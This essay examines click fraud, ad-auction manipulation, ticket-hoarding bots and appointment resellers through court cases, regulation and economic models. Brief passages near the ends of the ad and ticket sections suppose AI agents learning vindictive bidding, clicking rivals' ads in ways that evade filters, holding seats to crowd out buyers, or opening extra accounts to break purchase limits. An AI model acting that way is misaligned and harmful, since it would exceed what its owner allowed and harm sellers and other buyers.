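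Victims of click fraud have had trouble finding a law that covers it. In *Satmodo, LLC v. Whenever Communications, LLC* (2017), Satmodo, a satellite phone seller, alleged that a competitor had used automated clicks to exhaust its daily ad budget, including about 96 clicks within a few minutes on one day in August 2016. Satmodo said that when it blocked the addresses the clicks came from, the competitor switched to others. The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the claims under federal and state anti-hacking laws, partly because Satmodo hadn't properly alleged that anyone had accessed its own computers rather than the search engine's. The court allowed Satmodo to try those claims again. It also let an unfair competition claim proceed, but Satmodo could win only an order to stop the clicking on that claim, not damages.

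Satmodo then had to prove who had clicked. The competitor's expert checked a list of suspicious clicks and traced only 20 to the competitor's known IP addresses. Satmodo replied that the others could have come through proxy servers, which hide a computer's address. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California allowed Satmodo's expert to inspect the computers, phones and tablets that staff at the competitor's San Diego office used for work. The court noted that the inspection might find proof of click fraud, show that Satmodo was on a "goose-chase", or reveal that somebody had wiped the devices.

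A golf retailer called Motogolf made similar accusations against a competitor, Top Shelf Golf. *Online Golf Store's Computer Access Claim against Competitor Fails*, by the law firm Proskauer, explains that Motogolf had reported Top Shelf to suppliers for selling below their minimum prices. Motogolf alleged that Top Shelf retaliated by clicking on its ads until they disappeared. Motogolf sent letters forbidding Top Shelf to use its website or click on its ads, but in 2021 a Nevada judge dismissed its anti-hacking claim because the ads and the website remained open to the public despite the letters.

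But the judge allowed Motogolf to argue that the clicks had lost it future customers. According to Midpage (2021), Motogolf didn't have to name any of them, whereas Satmodo's similar claim had failed because it didn't name any. A year later the judge also accepted a revised anti-hacking claim that the clicks had disrupted Motogolf's website. A false-advertising claim failed again. Tushnet (2022), in *clicking on competitor's ads isn't commercial advertising or promotion*, agrees that the false-advertising model fits badly, though she notes that the harm did seem to result directly from the deception.

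Anti-hacking claims are easier to make when the two sides have a contract. Internet Cases, a legal blog, describes a claim that survived a motion to dismiss, in which the plaintiff sued a supplier it had paid to bring in job applicants under a contract that prohibited fake clicks. A rival advertiser usually has no such contract with its victim.

Click fraud lawsuits between competitors also seem uncommon. Goldman wrote in *Catching Up On Some Recent Click Fraud Rulings* in 2017 that click fraud cases had become rare after a wave of them a decade earlier. Filters may have improved, or advertisers may have decided that suing wasn't worth it. WickFire spent eight years in court and won no damages, so the expected penalty for draining a competitor's budget looks low. In these three disputes, people did the clicking themselves or allegedly used scripted bots.

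### Do filters remove the gain?

Search engines argue that competitors have little to gain from fake clicks because automatic filters remove most of them before the advertiser pays. They also refund advertisers who can show that some got through. Many platforms now pace budgets, showing an ad in only some auctions so that the money lasts all day.

A filter that catches fake clicks immediately protects the victim's budget. A refund compensates the victim, but if it comes a week later, the ad has already missed a day of customers and the attacker has already saved $120. Pacing keeps the ad from disappearing suddenly, but fake clicks still use up the budget, so the platform has to show the ad less often. If the second advertiser in the example appears in half of the auctions instead of none, the first still saves about $60.

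Outsiders find it hard to check how good the filters are, because a platform that explained its filter would also be explaining how to get past it. Fraud is also hard to study because, as Wilbur and Zhu describe, if researchers can recognise a fake click in the data, the advertiser could probably have recognised it too and claimed a refund. The lasting damage therefore comes from fraud that nobody can detect.

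The Click Fraud Network, a group of advertisers, agencies and search companies, estimated that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines and 28.1% of those on other websites may have been fraudulent in the third quarter of 2007. If filters were already stopping 90% of fake clicks, the search engine figure would imply almost two attempted fakes for every real click. That seems like a lot, so either the filters stopped a smaller share or the estimate was too high. The estimate also doesn't separate clicks by competitors from clicks by website owners. It is a reason to doubt that filters were nearly perfect in 2007, but it is weak evidence of how well they work now, almost twenty years later.

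Platforms could avoid the problem by charging for sales instead of clicks, since a fake customer who buys nothing would then cost the advertiser nothing. But advertisers would have a reason to hide sales, so the platform would need to see their sales records. Google tested this kind of pricing in 2007 and required participants to use its tracking software.

### When the auctioneer has a side

The company running an ad auction can look up bids that advertisers have to guess. Google ran an exchange that auctioned space for display ads, which appear on news sites and other web pages. It also ran the software many publishers used to sell their space and a tool through which advertisers bid, while competing bidding tools bought space on the same exchange. In Project Bernanke, which began in 2013, Google used records of past bids to change the bids it submitted for its own customers.

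In a lawsuit against Google, Texas and other states described the program roughly as follows. Suppose two of Google's customers bid $10 and $8 for a space and the best bid from a competing tool is $5. The winner would normally pay $8. If Google withholds the $8 bid, the exchange's price falls to $5, but Google can still charge its customer $8 and keep the extra $3 in a pool. It then uses the pool to raise a customer's bid in another auction that a competing tool would otherwise win. Google replied that other bidding tools had comparable data.

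Bernanke is harder to classify than click fraud, because bidding more to win an auction is ordinary competition. But the publisher in the first auction unknowingly helps pay for the higher bid in the second, and competing tools can't copy the method unless they have similar records and enough customers. Bernanke also affected every competing tool at once and cost very little to run, which are two of the conditions that make interference profitable.

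In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software publishers use to sell ads, and had unlawfully tied the two products together. She rejected the government's claim about a third market, for the networks through which advertisers buy. Google's Bernanke program operated on the buying side, so the ruling is weak evidence that the program was illegal. At a hearing on remedies that September, the Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its exchange. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion the same month for favouring its own advertising services.

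### What an AI agent could do with an ad account

In November 2025 Google and Amazon both announced AI agents that help advertisers set up and adjust campaigns. None of the disputes described above involved these agents. What such an agent could do to a competitor depends largely on its tools.

A learning algorithm that only sets bids can't click on ads, but it could learn vindictive bidding. Whether it would depends on the period its reward covers. Vindictive bidding wouldn't increase the reward of an algorithm that scores each auction separately, but it might for one that maximises profit over a whole day.

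An AI agent with a web browser could also click on a competitor's ads at varying intervals and spend time on the website afterwards, which would make its clicks harder to filter than those of a simple script. But running a language model for 500 visits costs money, and the attack in the earlier example is unprofitable if each click costs the attacker 24 cents or more. If AI models became cheaper, the attack would be more likely to be profitable.

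Agents that shop for people could drain sellers' ad budgets by accident. If someone asks for the cheapest satellite phone, an agent might open every ad, compare the prices and buy from one seller. The other sellers would also pay for the agent's visits. This isn't interference, because the customer is genuine, but a seller with a small budget might still disappear from the results by noon. Such visits would also make a rival's deliberate clicks harder to detect.

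## Bots that hold and hoard event tickets

Ad platforms charge more when several bidders want the same place, but concert tickets usually go on sale at a fixed price, first come, first served. Performers often set that price well below what some fans would pay. The average resale markup for the Korean band BTS's 2021 US concerts was close to 500% of face value, according to internal Ticketmaster documents quoted in *So Casually Cruel* (2026), a very critical report on the company by minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Ticketmaster belongs to the concert promoter Live Nation and by many estimates controls 80% of the US concert ticket market.

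Seats are limited, and people bought them up to resell long before bots existed. Roberts (2016) quotes a New York official who called ticket speculators "practically highwaymen" in 1901.

### What a free hold is worth

Ticket sites normally hold seats for a few minutes while a buyer enters card details, so that nobody else can take them during the payment. But if the hold is free, a reseller can use those minutes to look for a customer before paying.

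In the earlier example, a bot keeps a concert's last forty seats in its basket without paying. Suppose the seats cost $100 each and the bot's owner advertises them on another website for $180 each. When a customer orders a seat, the owner buys it and passes it on. The table compares this with buying all forty seats in advance, assuming that leftover tickets are worthless.

| Seats resold | Profit from buying all forty first | Profit from holding them and buying only what sells |
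|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$4,000 | $0 |
| 10 | −$2,200 | $800 |
| 20 | −$400 | $1,600 |
| 40 | $3,200 | $3,200 |

A reseller that buys tickets before finding customers has to sell 23 of them to make a profit, while one that holds tickets without buying them first makes a profit on the first sale.

The hold also creates demand at the higher price, since few people would pay $180 if the official site still had seats at $100. If the bot releases thirty seats an hour before the show and nobody buys them, the venue loses $3,000 in ticket sales.

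Holding seats is harder when other bots are waiting for them. With ten-minute holds, the bot has to win each seat back eleven times in two hours. It would nearly always succeed against people refreshing a web page, but even a 95% chance of beating other bots each time would leave it with about 23 of the forty seats.

A small charge for holding seats would probably end the practice. If the site charged $5 per seat for each ten-minute hold and refunded it on purchase, holding forty seats for two hours to sell ten would cost roughly $2,000, far more than the $800 profit. Genuine buyers would pay only if they decided not to buy.

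It is hard to say how often bots hold tickets without buying them. Roberts reports that New York's attorney general described bots putting hundreds of tickets on hold at checkout, but a bot that then buys those tickets is hoarding them, which is a different practice. None of the court cases below depends on seats that a broker held and never paid for.

### Speed and false names

Besides holding seats, ticket bots buy faster than people can and help their owners get around per-customer purchase limits. Neither practice is necessarily interference with rivals. A broker with fifty accounts makes money because the tickets are worth more than they cost, and would do so even on a ticket nobody else had noticed.

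Wiseguy Tickets relied mainly on speed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010), its programmers built a network of computers that flooded ticket sites the moment a sale opened and automatically solved CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that sites use to keep programs out. For one Bruce Springsteen concert in 2008, Wiseguy got nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on public sale. Three of the four men charged later pleaded guilty. Another broker's bot bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert in one minute, according to Mondaq's *New York Attorney General Unveils Latest Ticket Bot Enforcement Actions*. These bots were competing with people who had to type, so their lead was much larger than the microseconds that usually decide a race on a stock exchange.

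Buying starts to resemble holding when one reseller gets a large share of the best seats, because it may earn more by leaving some of them unsold. Suppose a reseller has 200 floor tickets and could sell all of them at $300 or 180 of them at $350. It would earn $3,000 more by leaving 20 seats empty.

### The Taylor Swift sale

The best-known ticket sale involving bots was for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour on 15 November 2022. Ticketmaster used its Verified Fan system, in which people register in advance and some receive a code to enter the sale. More than 3.5 million people registered and about 1.5 million got codes. In earlier sales, around 40% of those invited had bought tickets, averaging three each, and at that rate this sale would have sold 1.8 million. Ticketmaster sold over 2 million tickets that day, a record for a single artist, but its site partly broke down.

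Ticketmaster blamed bots and fans without codes. It counted 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak and about 1,750 for every ticket sold. To keep the site running, it slowed some queues and postponed other sales. About 15% of interactions went wrong, and some fans lost tickets already in their baskets. The Record reports traffic from 14 million fans and more than 3 billion bots, but the second number must be requests, since one bot can send millions.

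Live Nation's president, Joe Berchtold, later told a Senate committee that bots had attacked the servers that checked the codes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ticketmaster Claims Bot Attack Disrupted Taylor Swift Tour Sales* quotes him as saying that the bots didn't "acquire any tickets". If he is right, the attack hurt ordinary buyers without benefiting the people who launched it. Those people may not have meant to slow anyone down, because bots trying to guess codes would have produced much the same traffic.

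Ticketmaster had an obvious interest in blaming bots for the outages, but in emails that the Senate subcommittee obtained, its president attributed them to "old legacy pages". Both explanations may be partly true, since a surge of bot traffic does more damage to an old system.

### The BOTS Act in court

The main US law on ticket bots is the *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act. It prohibits getting around the technical measures that a ticket site uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or rules on the order of buying. It also prohibits knowingly selling tickets obtained that way. The Act doesn't prohibit a bot from buying quickly or holding seats without paying, unless the bot evades one of these measures.

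The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, brought its first cases under the Act in 2021, against three New York brokers. The FTC alleged that they bought more than 150,000 tickets using hundreds of fake accounts, programs that hid their internet addresses, and software that automatically found and reserved seats. The cases concerned both speed and purchase limits, and the reservations were at least partly a step towards buying. The brokers agreed to penalties of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million, because they couldn't afford the rest.

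In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, alleging that it evaded ticket purchase limits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) summarises the allegations that the firm and its partners obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, some under invented names and hundreds bought from strangers. They allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six, and 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four.

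| Alleged purchases | Tickets | Gain | Gain per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseguy, all events | 1.5 million | $25 million | $17 |
| Key Investment Group, November 2022 to December 2023 | 107,265 | $5.66 million | $53 |
| Key Investment Group, one Swift concert | 273 | $119,227 | $437 |
| Key Investment Group, one Springsteen concert | 1,530 | $20,901 | $14 |

The opinion calls Key Investment Group's gains revenue, but they are probably the amounts left after paying Ticketmaster, since $14 is too low a resale price for a Springsteen ticket. The brokers in the 2021 cases paid penalties of about $25 per ticket. If they had made $53 on each ticket, they would have kept more than half of their profit after the penalties.

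Key Investment Group argued that the BOTS Act didn't apply because it hadn't used bots, and that Ticketmaster had encouraged its purchases. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Act covers "any person" and that whether it applies doesn't depend on how strictly a ticket seller enforces its rules. He hasn't yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. *FTC Must Face Ticketers' Challenge To Its BOTS Act Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the brokers' own lawsuit, which challenges the FTC's reading of the Act, is also going ahead. If the FTC is right, a 2018 settlement with the state of Washington over ticket-buying software doesn't seem to have deterred one of the defendants.

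The FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in September 2025, alleging that Ticketmaster let brokers evade purchase limits. According to Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, the main allegations are that executives deliberately avoided stronger measures against bots and that the company gave brokers software for managing the tickets they resold. Ticketmaster collects a fee when it first sells a ticket and another if the ticket is resold on its site. The resale fees came to $3.7 billion between 2019 and 2024.

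Live Nation replies that Ticketmaster enforces its limits and that the Act is aimed at resellers. It has called the lawsuit a "perversion" of the law (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). A judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026. In November the government asked her to strike out ten of the company's twelve defences. The two sides have proposed trial dates in April and October 2028 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*).

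If the allegations are true, the company best placed to catch hoarders was earning money from them, which would make q in the payoff test very low. According to The Record, Ticketmaster had reported only one bot case to the FTC by the time Berchtold testified in January 2023.

The FTC has continued to pursue brokers. In July 2026 it filed a *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* against Elite Events and Tickets, a Georgia firm that also traded as smartscalpers.com. Law360's *Ticket Broker Pays $300K To Settle Concert Resale Claims* reports that a Georgia broker, apparently in the same case, agreed to pay $300,000 over claims that it hoarded tickets through intermediaries and proxies.

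The victims in these cases were ordinary buyers who might otherwise have got the same seats at the original price. Rival brokers missed out on tickets too, but none of the cases involved a bot attacking another bot. That fits Konrad's argument that sabotaging a single rival is rarely worthwhile in a crowded market. Wiseguy and the 2021 brokers used scripted bots, while Key Investment Group describes its operation as people with many accounts.

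### Does resale do any good?

Key Investment Group said the FTC's lawsuit "threatens to dismantle the secondary ticket market for live events" (The Daily Record, 2026). In *Testimony of Brian Berry* (2026), written on behalf of StubHub and other resale sites, Berry told senators that this market plays a vital role.

The economic argument for resale is that it can move tickets to the people who value them most, whereas first-come, first-served sales give them to the fastest buyers. If someone who values a concert at $120 sells a ticket to someone who values it at $300, the sale creates $180 of value, no matter who keeps the markup.

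But the chance of a markup also makes people spend money on being first. If five equally capable brokers compete for a ticket they could resell at a profit of $100, each has a one-in-five chance of getting it and will spend up to $20 on software, accounts and staff. Together they may spend the whole $100 only to determine who gets the ticket.

The economists Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen weighed these effects in *Resale and Rent-Seeking* (2014), using data on first sales and resales of tickets to major rock concerts. They estimated that resale increased the total value people got from the tickets by about 5%, but that the extra effort to buy early and the costs of reselling offset about a third of that gain.

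The brokers' argument therefore still holds, but the benefit is modest. The concerts took place in 2004, long before anyone had 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, so the share lost to the race could be quite different now. The argument also applies only to resale, not to unpaid holds, which can leave a seat empty even though somebody wanted it at $100.

### Auctions, named tickets and draws

Selling tickets at their market value would remove the reason to race for them. Ticketmaster tried this in the 2000s by auctioning some of the best seats at concerts. In *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, Aditya Bhave and Eric Budish compared the auction prices with resale prices on eBay and found that the auctions roughly doubled what performers earned from those seats and nearly eliminated the average resale profit. When V is close to zero, there is little to gain from using fast bots, extra accounts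 or free holds.

Ticketmaster nevertheless gave up the auctions. Many performers don't want to look greedy, and some want tickets to go to fans who could never win an auction. Dynamic pricing, where the seller adjusts prices to demand, has partly replaced them. The Senate subcommittee found that the number of dynamically priced concert tickets Ticketmaster sold in North America rose by more than 700% between 2019 and 2022. When Springsteen's 2023 tour went on sale, some seats cost over $4,000 and fans were furious. Those high prices may be one reason Key Investment Group apparently made so little on his tickets.

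A performer who wants to keep prices low can restrict resale instead. The subcommittee recommends that Congress consider capping resale prices. If the cap were 20% above face value, the reseller in the earlier example could charge only $120. Its profit on ten tickets would fall from $800 to $200, but the reseller would still risk nothing if it could hold the tickets for free.

Non-transferable tickets, which admit only the person named on them, go further. The evidence on them is mostly indirect. Ticketmaster noted in a 2021 presentation that it could have made millions more if the singer Bad Bunny had allowed resale from the start of the presale, so restrictions on resale evidently reduce it. Non-transferable tickets also hurt fans who fall ill, unless the seller offers refunds or runs an exchange at face value. And they do little against a reseller that holds seats and buys them only after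 finding a customer, because it can put the customer's name on the ticket. To prevent this, the site would have to ask for names before it holds the seats.

A lottery for the right to buy makes speed irrelevant. Ticketmaster's Verified Fan system works somewhat like a lottery, because only some of the people who register get a code. Ticketmaster reported that fewer than 5% of Swift's tickets had been resold or offered for resale, compared with 20–30% in sales without the system. This is encouraging, but the company published the figure four days after the sale and months before the first concerts, so brokers still had plenty of time to list more tickets.

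Draws also reward anyone who can enter many times. If Ticketmaster had given out Taylor Swift presale codes at random, each registered account would have had a 43% chance of getting one. A broker with 1,000 accounts could have expected about 430 codes, enough for almost 2,600 tickets at six each. A draw therefore works only as well as the seller's checks that each entrant is a different person.

### AI agents at the checkout

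At the end of 2026, the biggest ticket sellers welcome AI agents that bring them customers but are less keen on agents that buy tickets. Ticketmaster works with Google's AI search. A user can ask for two standing tickets to a concert this weekend, and the agent finds some and sends the user to Ticketmaster's checkout to pay. SeatGeek, which sells new and resale tickets, made its listings available in ChatGPT in March, The AI Musicpreneur reports. As of May 2026, Ticketmaster's terms prohibited automated purchasing, according to *Ticketmaster Terms of Use* (2026), a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.

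The resale marketplace XP lets an agent choose a seat and pay for it without leaving the chat, according to *You Can Now Buy Tickets with an AI Agent* (Daniela, 2026), a post on the company's website. XP has less reason than Ticketmaster to restrict bots, because its sellers already charge roughly what the market will bear and a bot that bought everything would have little to gain. Ticketmaster often sells seats for much less than their resale price, so a bot could profit by buying and reselling them.

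Bans on agents are hard to enforce. Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like 'complete anarchy'* (2026) reports that eBay and several other online retailers recently banned outside shopping agents, but that some users are getting around the bans. An AI agent that uses its owner's browser and account already looks like an ordinary customer, so it doesn't need the special network that Wiseguy used to pass for one.

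Requiring a person to complete the payment doesn't stop agents from holding seats, because the hold begins when the buyer selects a seat. If 10,000 agents each held three pairs of seats while asking their owners which they preferred, they would hold 60,000 seats, enough to make a stadium look sold out. A reseller's agent could do the same thing on purpose to keep other buyers out, and it would be hard to distinguish from agents that were only waiting for their owners to choose.

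An agent might also break a purchase limit without being told to, for example by opening a second account when its owner asks for eight tickets and the limit is four. Unlike the ban on spoofing, the BOTS Act doesn't require an intent to deceive. But the FTC can collect civil penalties only from someone who knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the conduct was illegal. An owner who merely asked for eight tickets might avoid a fine the first time, but would have a much weaker excuse after the seller sent a warning.

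## Appointment slots taken by bots

Public offices often give out appointments first come, first served, as venues do with tickets, but appointments are usually free or nearly so. Each appointment is in a named person's name, and an official checks who turns up, so a reseller can't pass it on like a concert ticket. Resellers who hoard appointments have learned to get around this by exploiting how offices handle cancellations. An unused slot is worthless once its time has passed, so offices want to refill cancelled slots quickly. Most let people cancel for free and put the slot straight back on the website.

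In 2014, when many Syrian refugees were trying to get visas, staff at the German consulate in Beirut saw appointment slots disappear almost as soon as they opened. Many of the people who had booked them never came. Resellers were selling the appointments for as much as $500, according to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021). The German Foreign Office asked a group of economists for help. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2021) presents their solution, a lottery.

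### Cancel and rebook

Suppose a consulate opens 20 slots and a reseller's bot books them all under invented names, which the website can't detect. The reseller then advertises the slots for $200 each. When a client pays, the bot cancels one booking, waits for the slot to reappear and books it again under the client's real name, so that it matches the client's passport at the appointment. The reseller can cancel the unsold slots or forget about them, and forgotten bookings would explain the no-shows in Beirut.

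Holding appointment slots with placeholder bookings is interference, just like holding concert seats without paying. The reseller risks even less with appointments, because a placeholder booking can last for weeks instead of minutes.

The reseller's bot could lose a slot between cancelling it and rebooking it, but it is faster than any person, and only its operator knows the slot is coming. German consulates tried delaying the release of cancelled slots, but a bot can keep checking until they appear. A second reseller would be a bigger problem, because if two equally fast bots watched the same website, each would lose about half of the slots it tried to pass to a client.

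### Why the reseller profits

An earlier version of the paper, Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), sets out the model in full. A number of people want one of m free slots, and each values a slot differently. A single reseller can enter the market at a fixed cost c and announce a price p. Each person then either pays the reseller or tries the website. The reseller is faster than everyone else and can move its bookings into clients' names.

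Its best strategy is to book every slot, however few clients it has, because nobody would pay if free slots were still available. Its expected profit is

p × E[min(m, B)] − c

where B is the number of people who value a slot at more than p, and E means the average over many rounds. In the version that the economists tested, five people want four slots, their values lie anywhere between 50 and 100 points with equal probability, and entering costs 150 points.

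| Price | Slots sold on average | Reseller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.00 | 50 |
| 60 | 3.67 | 70 |
| 70 | 2.92 | 55 |
| 80 | 1.99 | 9 |

At the best price, 60, an average of a third of a slot goes unused each round, even though there are fewer slots than people who want them. The five people gain about 15 points each. They would have gained 60 each if the office had drawn four names at random.

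If only three people want the four slots, the reseller can still book all four and charge people for them. To be sure of selling three, it has to charge 50 points each, which just covers its costs. If the entry cost were 100 points, it would make a profit of 50 by creating a shortage. Bots are cheap to run, so an office with slightly more slots than applicants isn't necessarily safe from resellers.

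### Drawing names once a day

Hakimov and colleagues propose that the office collect requests over a period, such as a day, and then allocate all the open slots together. If there are more requests than slots, a lottery decides who gets one. Each person can enter once, and a cancelled slot goes into the next day's draw. The economists compare this batch allocation to the frequent batch auctions suggested for stock exchanges, with a lottery in place of a price.

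A reseller could still flood the draw by adding 1,000 invented names to five real ones, and it would probably win all four slots. But it couldn't pass them to clients, because a cancelled slot would go back into a draw that the client might lose. The reseller can help a client only by entering the client's own name, which gives the client the same chance as entering without help, so the client has no reason to pay.

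The proposal has to both remove the advantage of speed and prevent slots from being transferred. If bots still had an advantage, people would hire them to book slots in the customer's name. If nobody checked names at the appointment, a reseller could win slots under invented names and sell them to anyone. The lottery is therefore a poor fit for many concerts, where checking everyone's identity would take too long.

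A reseller could also threaten to flood the draw unless people paid it to stop. In the model, it stops after one sale, so everyone would prefer somebody else to pay. The reseller can expect only about one buyer, whose payment wouldn't cover the cost of entering. A small fee for each entry would make the threat too expensive to carry out.

Fees are less effective under first come, first served. A refundable deposit costs a reseller money only on the slots it fails to sell. In the example, that is a third of a slot per round, so a deposit of 10 points would reduce a profit of 70 points by about 3. Deposits work much better against someone who holds forty seats and sells ten.

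A waiting list would also stop resale, because a cancelled slot would go to the next person in line. But people wouldn't know when their turn would come, and some would join long before they needed to. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat has reached 20 years, parents put newborn babies on the list.

### The lottery in the laboratory

To test this idea, Hakimov and colleagues ran an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin with 240 participants in 40 groups, each with one reseller and five people who might want a slot. Each group played 40 rounds, and the booking system or the number of people looking for a slot changed every five rounds. The table shows the results from the second time the groups played under each set of conditions.

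| Booking system | People wanting four slots | Resellers who entered | Reseller's average profit | Average gain for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 23 | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20 | 55 |
| Lottery | 5 | 20.5% | −23 | 69 |
| Lottery | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

The profits are in points per round, with resellers who stayed out counted as earning zero. The economists scaled up the gains in the five-person rounds to allow for the missing slot.

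Resellers made money only when slots were scarce and allocated first come, first served. Many took time to realize that they wouldn't profit under the lottery. With five people competing, 29 of the 40 resellers entered in the first lottery round and only six in the last. About a quarter of those who entered applied for exactly four slots, as if they were still using the old system.

Even in the best conditions for them, resellers earned much less than the predicted 70 points. In 24% of the cases where a slot was worth more than its price, people refused to buy, giving up 16 points on average. They may have hoped to get a free slot or wanted to punish the reseller. An AI agent told to get an appointment for no more than a certain price would probably pay, so resellers might earn more from AI agents than they did from students.

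The experiment is good evidence that the lottery removes the incentive to resell, but weaker evidence of what would happen on a busy website. Every group played first come, first served before the lottery, and each had only one reseller, whose speed advantage was built into the rules. Some resellers also flooded the lottery with entries at a loss, and about 10% of the slots went unused when five people wanted them. A real office would still have to deal with bots whose owners were careless or spiteful.

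### British driving tests

The average wait for a driving test in Great Britain was 22 weeks in September 2025, up from five in February 2020. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, couldn't hire examiners fast enough to clear the backlog from the pandemic. A weekday test costs £62, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) reports that some people paid up to £500 for one through a third party. Of the 21,656 people who answered a government question on the subject, 31% had used a reseller, though people with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply.

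Resellers here couldn't invent names, because a booking needs the licence number of a learner who has passed the theory test. They used real learners' numbers, sometimes without the learners' knowledge. They could also swap tests instead of cancelling and rebooking them. The website let driving instructors swap two pupils' tests so that the readier pupil went first, but it didn't check that the person making the swap was an instructor. A client would book any test, perhaps five months away, and the reseller would exchange it for an earlier one. The earlier slot never went back on public sale, so no other bot could take it. The reseller also received the client's later slot, which it could sell to somebody else as the date approached.

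The number of swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests. Many of these were probably honest, but some learners' licence numbers appeared in more than 100 swaps.

Requests to the booking site rose from about 10 million a day in September 2024 to 50 million a day in September 2025, or roughly 10,000 for every test taken. Bot developers got round one important DVSA defence within a day. DVSA closed 880 business accounts between January and September 2025 but couldn't say what difference this had made.

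Learners made the shortage worse too. Many booked a test wherever they could find one, hoping to move it later. In September 2025, people with tests booked in Inverness lived an average of 133 kilometres away, compared with 13 kilometres for West Wickham in London. Each of them held only one slot, but their bookings left fewer slots for people in Inverness.

DVSA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* lists three steps in which the government changed the rules. From 31 March, learners could change a booking only twice, instead of six times. From 12 May, it became illegal to book, change or swap a test for someone else. From 9 June, learners could move a test only to one of the three nearest centres or back to the one they had first booked. DVSA also began checking identities when learners swapped tests.

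These rules make swaps much harder for resellers, but somebody who controls several learners' accounts can still cancel and rebook. Cancelling resets the limit on changes, according to DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026), and the £62 fee is fully refunded with at least ten working days' notice. The reseller would now have to compete with the public to rebook the slot each time, and it could lose its bookings if DVSA noticed. DVSA has suspended online booking for 1,178 licence numbers, according to *New driving test booking rules*. *Taking stronger action against those breaking the rules* reports that DVSA has also cancelled 450 tests because the same payment card had been used for many different learners.

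DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) gives figures from before and after the changes:

| Measure | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments still available to book | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Test centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| Weeks until at least 10% of appointments are free | 22.1 | 20.7 |
| Median time from booking to test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

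Slots became easier to find, but the typical learner waited longer for one. DVSA says it expected the longer wait because the new rules closed off unofficial ways of finding earlier tests. By October the median wait had fallen to 10.3 weeks.

The rules probably helped, but DVSA also had 10.9% more examiners in July than a year earlier, and they carried out a record number of tests that month. The figures don't show how much each contributed. DVSA's update gave no figure for bot traffic, so it doesn't show whether the bots left the booking system or just got fewer slots.

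### Visas in India and tables in New York

In March 2025 the US Embassy in India said it was cancelling about 2,000 visa appointments made by bots and suspending the accounts behind them. Hakimov and colleagues had already listed the US consulate in Chennai among their examples of the trade in appointments in 2019.

Cancelling the appointments was a stronger deterrent than a small fine because it took away what whoever booked them had gained. But if agents had made some of the bookings for real applicants, those people also lost their interviews. And unless the embassy changed how it released the slots, the fastest bot could book them again. The embassy's announcement included no measure of bot activity, so it doesn't show whether the cancellations had a lasting effect.

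Restaurant reservations are harder to protect because few restaurants ask for identification. A reseller doesn't need to cancel and rebook if the customer can give the name on the booking. A lottery would fail for the same reason.

New York State's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect in February 2025, bars websites from listing or selling a restaurant's reservations without the restaurant's written agreement. That should lower the resale value of hoarded reservations, because resellers have no reputable site to advertise them on. But the law doesn't stop bots from booking tables, and private sales are hard to detect. There seems to be no public count of bot bookings from before and after the law, so its effect on them is unknown.

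### Do booking services help people who can't search?

People who run or use booking services say that not everyone can spend the day refreshing a website. A nurse on a long shift may gladly pay someone else to do it. Some services don't hoard slots. The National Audit Office distinguishes resellers from cancellation checkers, which watch for a free slot and either alert the learner or try to book it. Checkers may also prevent waste by filling cancelled slots. Learners cancelled almost 85,000 tests in 2024–25, and DVSA doesn't know how many of those slots somebody else used.

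This defence works well for checkers but poorly for resellers, whose clients need help partly because resellers have already taken the slots. Neither service adds examiners, so when one learner gets an earlier test, another usually gets a later one.

One possible benefit of resale, getting slots to the people who need them most, was slight in the Berlin experiment. Hakimov and colleagues ranked the five people in each round from 1 (valued a slot most) to 5 (valued it least). If the top four always got the slots, their average rank would be 2.5, and a random draw would give 3. In rounds where all four slots went to people who wanted them, the average was 2.88 under first come, first served and 3.01 under the lottery. Outside the laboratory, the price someone will pay also depends on income, so a learner who needs a licence to start an apprenticeship may value the test more than anyone and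 still not have £500.

Under the new British rules, even honest instructors can no longer book tests for their pupils or see which tests are available. DVSA says it has no current plans to give them view-only access, but it does plan to let learners who need extra support appoint someone to handle their booking.

### An honest assistant that never stops checking

Suppose a learner asks an AI agent to find an earlier test, and the agent checks the site every five seconds. It holds one booking, in the learner's real name, and releases the old slot when it moves to an earlier one. This isn't interference, because the agent would do the same if nobody else wanted a test. It also does much less harm than a reseller, who can keep twenty people waiting while looking for a buyer.

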